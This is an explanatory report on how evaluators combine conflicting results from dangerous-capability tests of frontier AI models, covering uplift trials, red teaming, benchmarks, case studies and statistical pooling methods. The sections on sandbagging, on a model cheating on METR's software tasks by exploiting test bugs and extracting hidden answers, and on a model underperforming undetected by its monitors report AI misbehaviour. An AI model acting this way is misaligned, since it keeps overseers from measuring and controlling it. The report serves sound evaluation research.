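# Combining conflicting results from dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

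## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure and why their results conflict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Developers run these evaluations on their most advanced models, called frontier models, before releasing them, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. The results affect whether a developer releases a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. A model usually goes through several evaluations, whose results often conflict. Someone then has to combine the results into one judgement, and the method they choose can change the judgement.

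The judgement usually concerns a capability threshold, a stated level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes large developers' safety policies as nested if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has crossed the threshold in some field, the developer applies measures it fixed in advance, which range from limiting access to verified users to withholding the model from the public. Nearly all of these policies set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

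The thresholds are mostly described in words. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, quote OpenAI's concern with "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices and Anthropic's with models that "significantly help" people deploy such weapons. No test score translates directly into either phrase. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers use evaluations to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, even though evaluations measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses.

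### The main types of evaluation

The cheapest evaluation is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a standard scoring method. It measures what the model knows, such as whether it can spot the error in a laboratory protocol, without requiring anyone to use the answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to produce, warns that models can reach the right answers to multiple-choice questions by shortcuts, which inflates their scores. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once many of them score near the top.

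In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. The UK institute (AISI) runs a suite of narrow cyber tasks of this kind. The result may be the share of tasks the model solves, or the longest task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Agent tasks are closer to the work of carrying out an attack than question benchmarks are, but the model still works alone.

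In expert red teaming, specialists act as attackers and probe the model for harmful help. They can adapt to what they find, which a fixed benchmark does not allow. The results depend heavily on the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Vaccaro and colleagues object that the exercise tends to end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on it. Red teams also rarely report what the same person could have done with a search engine.

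A randomised trial fills that last gap. It measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The organisers assign participants by lot to work with the model or with conventional resources only, and then compare the groups. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple ratio:

U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it)

A ratio of 1 means the model gave no help, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. If unaided participants cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. The authors say this case needs the closest scrutiny. They also want a third condition, in which the model works alone, to show whether participants contribute anything or merely pass on its output. Trials are slow and expensive, and having participants do the real task would be unethical. They work on a harmless proxy instead,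 but success at the proxy does not always predict success at the real task.

### Causes of disagreement

Some disagreement is sampling noise. Suppose access to a model raises a novice's chance of success from 10% to 30%, and a trial compares ten novices who have the model with ten who don't. In about one such trial in five, the aided group will do no better than the unaided group by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues find that underpowered studies, which are too small to reliably detect the effect being tested, dominate the literature on uplift. They recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. They also reject "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. To claim that a model gives no meaningful help, a researcher should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within bounds set beforehand.

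Larger samples would not remove a conflict between evaluations that measure different quantities. A model may answer virology questions at expert level and still be of little use to a novice who does not know what to ask. In that case, the benchmark score and the result of a trial with novices are both correct. Such differences are easy to miss because evaluators use the same words for different quantities. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses "uplift" for any gain in human performance from access to AI, AISI uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means a change in performance from one model version to the next. Evaluators also assume different attackers, and Zhang finds that they routinely leave this assumption unstated. More generally, Kaur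 (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed rate of harmful output depends on the model, the method used to elicit the output, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling of prompts. A change in any of the last four alters the rate even when the model stays the same.

The effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's abilities, called elicitation, can affect results more than differences between models do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws in a buffer-overflow benchmark. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. The token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write, also affects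 results, though less dramatically. AISI found that the model solved about 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite only when it could process at least 10 million tokens (fragments of text), and some tasks needed up to 50 million. An evaluator with a smaller budget would have recorded those tasks as failures. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. They may therefore report weaker capabilities than the developer does, even when both test the same model.

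Elicitation can also fall short because the model itself holds back. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance in a test, as distinct from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. Experimenters have observed it, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use. If a model recognises that it is being tested and follows a single policy of underperforming in every test, then, as Kaur notes, that policy limits how much information all the evaluations together can provide. Several evaluations that find no dangerous capability may therefore reflect the same concealment, which weakens the case for letting them outvote one that does find it.

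Finally, people interpret the same data differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original results. Evaluations leave even more room for judgement when they rely on red-team transcripts or vaguely worded thresholds. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that two experts who read the same articles and reach different conclusions are not independent sources, so combining their conclusions can show how far they agree but adds no new evidence.

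### Why a failed task bounds capability weakly

Barnett and Thiergart treat a model's success on a task as conclusive evidence that it can do the task, which sets a lower bound on its capability. Failure doesn't set an upper bound, because the model may succeed later with better tools or further training, and there is no principled method for telling when elicitation has gone far enough. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic warned it might soon be unable to rule out the next threshold with any clarity. The upper bound is also uncertain when a model passes a test almost perfectly. AISI could place only a very loose upper limit on the ability of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they succeeded so often on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite.

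When harmful answers are rare, a test that finds none may prove little. Kaur compares two models on a benchmark of 520 prompts, one that gives harmful help once in 1,000 prompts and one that gives it once in 2,000. The more dangerous model will produce no harmful answers in about 59% of runs and the safer one in about 77%, so a single run without harmful answers does little to distinguish them.

A failure to draw out harm can also count as evidence. Kaur calculates that if the harm rate in question is one in 100, a clean run over the same 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer would be. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the test's results differ between dangerous and safe models. If a red team draws out harm from dangerous models nine times in ten and from safe ones once in ten, one failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine.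 Those rates are illustrative, and the real ones are largely unmeasured for the gravest harms.

For misuse by people, evaluators can establish a sufficient upper bound by getting more out of the model than any attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle and think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they doubt that evaluators can match a state with its own specialists.

### Randomness and ignorance

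More trials of the same test reduce the randomness from sampling, but they don't resolve ignorance about whether a model held back or whether a proxy task resembles the real one. Risk analysts call the randomness aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty, and a single probability mixes the two.

Lohn, whose subject is expert estimates of AI catastrophe, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. If asked for a probability, the observer might answer 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have a star. Lohn also writes the observer's position as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives the evidence for a star, the evidence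 against it and the ignorance. The ignorance is the gap between the evidence for a star (1/6) and its plausibility (4/6). If the observer saw every side, the ignorance would fall to zero, and the evidence, plausibility and probability would all be equal.

The answer of 1/3 assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If the observer gives each hidden side an even chance of a star, the probability becomes 5/12. Nothing about the die supports either assumption, and the figures 1/6 and 4/6 depend on neither. A defender of probability can reply that a distribution over possible dice would also record the ignorance. Lohn agrees that distributions are better than single numbers, but objects that using one means assuming a shape for the uncertainty that the evidence rarely justifies.

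### An invented example

A developer wants to know how much its new model would help an attacker. The case and its numbers are invented. The developer distinguishes four levels of help: none, modest, serious and extreme. Its capability threshold is serious, so serious or extreme help would require it to strengthen its safeguards. It has three sources, meaning evaluations or assessors whose results it will combine. Evaluation A is a question benchmark, and the model's score suggests serious help. Evaluation B is a small randomised trial with novices, which finds no uplift. Evaluation C is an assessment by an expert red team, which reports modest help.

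Any of the causes above could explain this conflict. B may have had too few novices to detect a real effect. A tests the model's knowledge, while B tests what novices manage to do with it, so both results could be correct. C's experts may have had too little time, and another team might have interpreted their transcripts as evidence of serious help. An assessor who relies on the most alarming result will conclude that the model has crossed the threshold. One who trusts B, because only B had a control group, will see no cause for concern, and one who chooses the middle result will place the model one grade below the threshold.

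A combination rule is a procedure that takes the statements of several sources and returns one. Using an explicit rule at least lets others inspect a choice that might otherwise be made by habit. Probabilistic pooling takes the arithmetic or geometric average of the probabilities that the sources assign to each outcome. Rules for ordered grades use only the ranking of the outcomes, for example by taking the median grade, and assume nothing about the distance between grades. In possibility theory, each source rates every outcome from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (fully possible), and the rules keep either what all the sources allow or what at least one of them allows. Belief functions let each source divide one unit of support among sets of outcomes and leave some of it uncommitted to represent ignorance. The rules for combining belief functions differ mainly in how they handle support for outcomes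 that cannot all be true.

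## Real disagreements and how developers settle them now

In four cases from 2026, evaluators and developers had to reach a judgement from results that conflicted or that they did not fully trust. They explained their conclusions in words rather than with a formula, but each gave some results more weight than others. Those choices amount to an unstated rule for combining results.

### A laboratory trial that disagreed with the benchmarks

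By 2025, the leading language models outscored experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models would help beginners do laboratory work.

The randomised trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They worked on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus common in gene therapy. All participants had internet access, but AI tools were blocked for 76 of them. The other 77 could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous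 requests. Participants received no protocol, so they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling of the success rate. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) had forecast success rates of 27% with the models and 12% without.

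Other measures from the same trial favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the aided group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the unaided group, and the aided group did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the aided group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a post hoc Bayesian model. It estimates the effect on each task partly from that task's results and partly from the others, and it allows for differences in participants' skill. On a typical task of this kind, access to the AI models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The probability that access helped at all is 85.5% for the typical task and 77.8% for the core sequence.

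This pooling is an explicit rule for combining results, but it works because the five tasks share the same participants and measure of success. It cannot combine the estimate of 1.4 with a benchmark score. Hong and colleagues instead suggest reasons why the trial and benchmark results differ. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and an expert can spot a wrong answer that a novice would follow. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and aided participants were no better than the others at requesting the correct materials. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the aided group never uploaded an image. But heavier use did not predict success in cell culture, so more prompting would probably not have closed the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

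The researchers conclude that benchmarks may overstate the help to untrained novices and that their trial may understate the help to more proficient ones. In effect, they treat the two results as answers to different questions. A developer whose threshold concerns novices would then put more weight on the trial, which measured novices directly. But trial results go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model released a year after the trial began, gives it a score of 0.56 on a virology benchmark where experts average 0.221. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and better tools could help more.

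### Three scores from one set of runs

The difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was how to score a single test. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, ran it on a suite of software tasks to measure its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

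The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting the attempts in which the model cheated as failures fits the test's purpose of finding out whether the model can do the task, but the model might also have succeeded without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them avoids both errors but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. Averaging the three figures would not help either, because they all come from the same runs and a mean adds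 no evidence. The arithmetic mean is at least 117 hours and the geometric mean at least 60.

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

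The implicit rule is to give a broken measurement almost no weight and rely on background evidence instead. That was probably better than applying the standard method mechanically, which would have produced an estimate of 11.3 hours and a respectable-looking interval. But a trend can't be used to detect a model that departs from it, and testing against thresholds is partly meant to catch such departures. The benchmark scores came from the developer, so they were not an independent check. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR understood this review to cover confidential information and says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

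### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a High and a Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also meets the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

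OpenAI's post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. Without waiting for a firmer result, OpenAI restricted network and tool access, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. It also said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

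By 1 September, OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to receive that designation (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI had doubts about this result because Astra might have seen the test material during training, a problem known as contamination. So it built a new benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it while producing much less text, and it also discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of the protected environment of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

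OpenAI replaced the test that produced the suspect score rather than keeping the score and giving it less weight. When there is time, replacing a test is better than any combination rule. The later results agreed with the first. The model also succeeded on the later tests, and failures on other tests cannot cancel those successes.

The conclusion still required some judgement. The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, while the expert assessments that OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI says it based the conclusion on its investigation as a whole, but does not say which of the two conditions Astra met or how many systems would count as "many". It also measured Astra on the V8 benchmark with access meant for defensive security work, not in the configuration that ordinary users receive. That is the right choice for judging capability, but a reader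 who compared the result with a test of the public version would wrongly see a conflict between them.

A negative verdict on the same model would have been harder to defend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform on evaluations, could do so without its monitors noticing. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company does not claim that Astra does so unprompted. Still, it makes a poor score from such a model weaker evidence, without weakening the evidence from its successful exploits.

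### Significant uplift below the threshold

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but said that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

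The two statements are compatible because CB-2 is about replacing experts, and a model can speed up a capable team without replacing anyone on it. It is harder to say whether the evidence supports this distinction. Anthropic calls the judgement much less clear than for earlier models and places Mythos 5 near the border.

The strongest sign that the model had crossed the threshold came from a plant biology exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant pathology specialists and three generalists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that the model made up for the difference in specialist knowledge. Expert graders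 estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Six teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, though. If generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with equal skill, which may fit Anthropic's reading, but an exercise this small could also miss a real difference. Because all six teams had the model, nobody knows how far apart they would have been without it.

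Anthropic found further evidence for CB-2 in red teaming. Experts called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had supplied work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. The model also predicted well which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, even when testers gave it misleading training data that made earlier models perform worse.

Anthropic weighs these results against the two weaknesses it considers most disqualifying. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought new, and its strategic judgement was poor. It carried out plans with flaws it had already detected, and it overlooked how errors build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic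 also could not test in the laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

The reasoning resembles a weakest-link rule. CB-2 concerns an entire project, from designing an agent to deploying it, so excellent performance at one stage does not make up for failure at another. By contrast, meeting either of the two conditions in OpenAI's Critical threshold is enough. A threshold's wording therefore partly determines, before any test begins, how results should be combined. One objection to the weakest-link reading is that people on a well-resourced team may supply the ideas and judgement the model lacks. Anthropic's warning about such teams lends this objection some support.

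Anthropic also gives less weight to impressive scores and short trials. In its experience, AI models do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting the best scientific performance out of them takes expertise and repeated attempts. This discount is plausible, and the trial by Hong and colleagues supports it. But weak elicitation makes models look less capable than they are, and Anthropic expects better tools and prompting to remove some of the weaknesses its testers found, such as invented citations and data. Discounting high scores without also adjusting for weak elicitation makes a verdict below the threshold more likely.

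Anthropic's safeguards did not depend entirely on the verdict. The company released the public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict help with advanced biological research, and planned to give vetted users access to the fuller capabilities. The June verdict applies only to that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers its more capable successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

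### The rules behind current verdicts

Developers can sometimes settle a disagreement with one test that a model would have to pass if it had the dangerous capability. If the model fails, they rule the capability out, even if other evaluations gave higher grades. In the invented example of the previous section, a developer who accepted the novice trial (B) as such a test would conclude that the model gives no help, whatever the benchmark (A) and the red team (C) found. The procedure is clear and takes little effort, but it is only as good as the claim that a model with the capability could not fail the test.

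It also stops working as models improve. Anthropic's recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of the automated tasks it once used to judge whether a model could speed up AI research. Anthropic now bases its verdict mainly on staff experience with the model in daily work and on measurements of the pace of progress, rather than on these tasks. For two earlier models, it had argued that they must be below the threshold because a more capable model was. It could not use this argument for Mythos 5, which was more capable than any model it had assessed before.

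When no test can rule out a capability, a developer may assume that the model has it. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary, and OpenAI acted on the same principle in August. In its simplest form, the implicit rule is to use the highest grade that any source reports. In the invented example, that grade is "serious," from A. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would require the top grade, because none of the three evaluations excludes extreme help. In practice, developers want some positive sign of the capability first, and OpenAI cited Astra's strong results as its reason for concern.

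A precautionary grade has drawbacks if it turns out to be wrong. OpenAI expects the safeguards on Astra to sometimes slow or stop some legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. The grade also tends to become permanent, because failed tasks are weak evidence that a model can't do something, which makes it hard to justify lowering the grade.

For expert panels, Anthropic instead has specialists score the model's uplift on a standard scale and summarises where the scores fall. In chemistry, experts rated the model's help at or near specialist level, which was higher than the median rating in biology. They occasionally rated it close to the level of a world-leading expert. This kind of summary reflects the middle of the panel, so the result in the invented example would be modest uplift.

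The median rating is a sensible choice if the experts are all estimating the same quantity and differ only through error. The chemistry tests did not quite meet this condition, because Anthropic observed that users with more expertise got more out of the model. A rating near the top may therefore come from the person who used the model best. An attacker with the same skill would get the same help, so the median would hide the most important result. Agreement between panels can also be misleading. An outside panel run by the consulting firm Deloitte reached conclusions consistent with those of the other biology experts, but participants in these exercises generally worked with the same early version of the model, so any weakness peculiar to that version would have affected every panel.

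The last step is usually an overall judgement. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings from automated tests, uplift trials, red teams and outside assessments. Colleagues comment on the analysis, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for the safety policy, makes the final decision. In effect, they give each source of evidence a weight without writing the weights down.

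There is a good case for not fixing in advance how much weight each evaluation result gets. No formula written in advance would have accounted for a model cheating its way through METR's suite. In a smaller example, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a virology task, below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the 0.81 that the earlier Mythos Preview scored. Anthropic examined the answers, found that they were shorter and skipped small steps that earned marks, and concluded that the lower score did not indicate a less capable model. A fixed rule would have recorded a decline. But the same freedom lets a developer find reasons to dismiss results it dislikes, and an outsider cannot easily distinguish this from sound judgment when the developer sets the weights only after seeing the results.

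Developers do write explicit rules for individual tests. One automated evaluation measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic assigns low concern if the model evades at least one screening method for all ten test pathogens, and high concern if it evades every method for at least one pathogen. Mythos 5 produced workable designs that evaded at least one method for two of the ten pathogens, which did not reach even the low level. The rule is open to dispute, but anyone can read it and check how it was applied. Anthropic describes no comparable rule for combining this result with the red teams' results.

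Outsiders have reviewed the policies behind such verdicts. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most policies also left unclear who makes or can veto the final decision, and used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

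These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored policies as they stood in 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic was applying version 3.3 of its own. The finding about final decisions still matters for choosing a combination rule, because if a policy does not say who decides, readers cannot know whether one worried assessor can stop a release or can only contribute to the discussion.

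### What regulators ask for

The European Union and California now refer to these policies in law. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires a safety policy that meets set criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish their policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. It would be especially hard to show that a company violated its method for weighing conflicting evaluations if it had never stated that method.

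The European Code asks companies to estimate risk but leaves the form largely open. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it accepts a risk score, a matrix of probability and impact, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in numbers or words. Its examples include a grade such as "moderate" or "critical" and a range of probabilities paired with a range of damages in euros. The choice matters for combining results because a company can average probabilities, but it cannot soundly average grades without assuming how far apart they are. Ziosi and colleagues find that the Code lacks specific guidance on how to present these estimates so that they show uncertainty and remain useful for decisions.

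The Code requires a safety margin, which in Ziosi and colleagues' account is the closest it comes to a rule for conflicting evidence. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, evaluations that failed to draw out what the model can do, and safeguards that users may get around. In the invented example, a margin of one grade would raise the red team's rating from "modest" to "serious", so even a developer who trusted the red team most would need stronger safeguards. A margin therefore corrects for doubts that apply to all the sources at once, which averaging cannot do. But someone still has to choose its size, and Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' policies often include no margin.

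The Code also requires independent outside assessors under certain conditions, and companies must give their reasons for going ahead with a release. Both requirements make it easier to inspect how the evidence was weighed. But outside assessment adds less than it seems to if the developer chooses and pays the assessor, sets the scope or can block publication. Ziosi and colleagues say these arrangements are common in early audits. An outside result obtained this way may share the developer's blind spots.

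Researchers have not yet settled how to combine all this evidence. Ziosi and colleagues call for methods that would systematically combine capability evaluations, uplift studies, usage data and incident reports in one model of a risk. Some researchers have started developing such methods. One group divides an attack into a sequence of steps, estimates the likelihood of each step without AI, uses benchmarks to estimate how much AI changes that likelihood, and combines the estimates statistically. It has applied the method to nine models of cyber risk.

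Ziosi and colleagues also find that methods for judging a model's overall risk remain underdeveloped. Judging overall risk means combining different risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than several results about one capability, but both tasks require choosing a rule. Established industries sometimes accept a risk if the company has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Under the opposite rule, a single unacceptable risk would make the whole model unacceptable. Developers mostly decide on each risk separately, and their policies often leave unstated how to combine those decisions.

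## Turning a test result into evidence about a threshold

A combination rule works only if every source addresses the same question. In the invented example, the question is which of the four levels of help, from none to extreme, the new model would give an attacker. None of the three evaluations gives that level directly. Evaluation A gives the share of test questions the model got right, evaluation B a difference between two groups of novices, and evaluation C a written judgement by experts. Someone has to convert each result into a statement about the four levels, and the conversion can affect the verdict as much as the choice of rule.

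### Checking that the sources measure the same thing

Two studies of novices seem to disagree about how much AI models help. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the estimate for a typical task was a factor of about 1.4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covers biology problems that novices solved at a computer, reports 4.16. Part of the gap comes from how the effect was measured. The 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, while accuracy in the computer study rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. The rest probably reflects the tasks, since a chatbot can help more with answering questions about cells than with keeping cells alive. Even in the computer study, the models did not help on every benchmark. On a long-form virology test, novices scored 0.582 without them and 0.534 with them, which is statistically similar. Because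 the effect varies so much by task, an average of 1.4 and 4.16 would not describe any of these tasks.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep such quantities separate. Their framework follows an attacker's path through a model in three stages. To measure knowledge, they ask the model 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. To measure defence, they have an automated red-team agent press it for dangerous help in 298 five-round scenarios. To measure harm, they send 200 open-ended requests and record how often the model fails to comply, and how usable its answers are when it does. They give each model a profile with one entry per stage and never add the entries up, because knowledge is on a log-odds scale, defence and severity are in rubric points, and non-compliance is a proportion.

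Across 12 commercial models released over 41 months, the correlations between stages were between 0.33 and 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in defence, where scores ranged from 60.2 to 99.6 out of 100. Models that resisted pressure well did not give less usable answers once they complied. The correlations are imprecise with only 12 models, but no stage looks like a safe substitute for another.

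A profile also lets a developer select the entries relevant to its threshold. If the threshold concerns the model without safeguards, the defence score doesn't belong in the calculation, because it measures how hard the capability is to reach. Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as a refusal. In the most extreme case, 78.6% of dialogue turns came back empty, which they attribute to filtering by the service that delivers the model. A developer who read that defence score as a sign of low capability would be mistaking the service's filtering for a limit on what the model can do.

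Even within one stage, an average score can hide important differences in risk. Suppose one model refuses nine requests in ten and scores 80 for severity on the tenth, while another always complies and scores 8 each time. Both average 8 points per request, but an attacker who can keep trying would choose the first model.

An AI judge's scores can also be on the wrong scale. Jin and colleagues compared an AI judge with three human experts. It ranked the answers in a broadly similar order, but scored them about 18 points too high for harm and 24 too high for defence. They therefore use its scores to rank models and not to measure absolute risk, so the scores can't be compared with a fixed threshold. A narrow confidence interval around the judge's average would not reveal the error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics on raw AI-judge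 scores for this sort of reason.

### Modelling the noise within each source

Suppose a developer treats any model that answers more than 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly as a concern. Few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous. *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from AISI (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), raises this problem and recommends estimating the probability that the model's true success rate is above 25%.

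The simplest way to do this is the beta-binomial model. Let θ be the model's true success rate, and suppose it solves y of n tasks. The analyst starts with a beta distribution for θ, written Beta(α, β), which has the same effect as having already seen α successes and β failures. The results then update it:

θ | y ~ Beta(α + y, β + n − y)

The new average is (α + y) / (α + β + n). Suppose a model solves 3 out of 10 tasks and the starting distribution is Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely. The result is Beta(4, 8), with an average of 33% and a 95% interval from about 11% to 61%. The probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is 71%. If the model had solved 30 out of 100 tasks, that probability would be about 88%, although the raw score is the same.

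A hierarchical model estimates α and β from the AI model's results on related tasks. If those results point to α = 12 and β = 8, a typical success rate of 60%, then 3 successes out of 10 give an average of 15/30, or 50%. With 30 out of 100, the average is 42/120, or 35%. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and it pulls results from small tests closer to the typical rate than results from large ones. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. For results with more than two grades, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) replaces the beta distribution with its many-outcome version, the Dirichlet distribution.

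Pooling results also requires deciding what the overall score should measure. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and it solved about 47% of 1,257 coding problems and 84% of 6,768 reasoning problems. Counting every answer equally gives an overall score of about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. Their hierarchical model puts the overall score about midway between the two domains, at roughly 66%. With a threshold of 75%, whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached it would depend on whether the developer gave equal weight to each question or to each domain.

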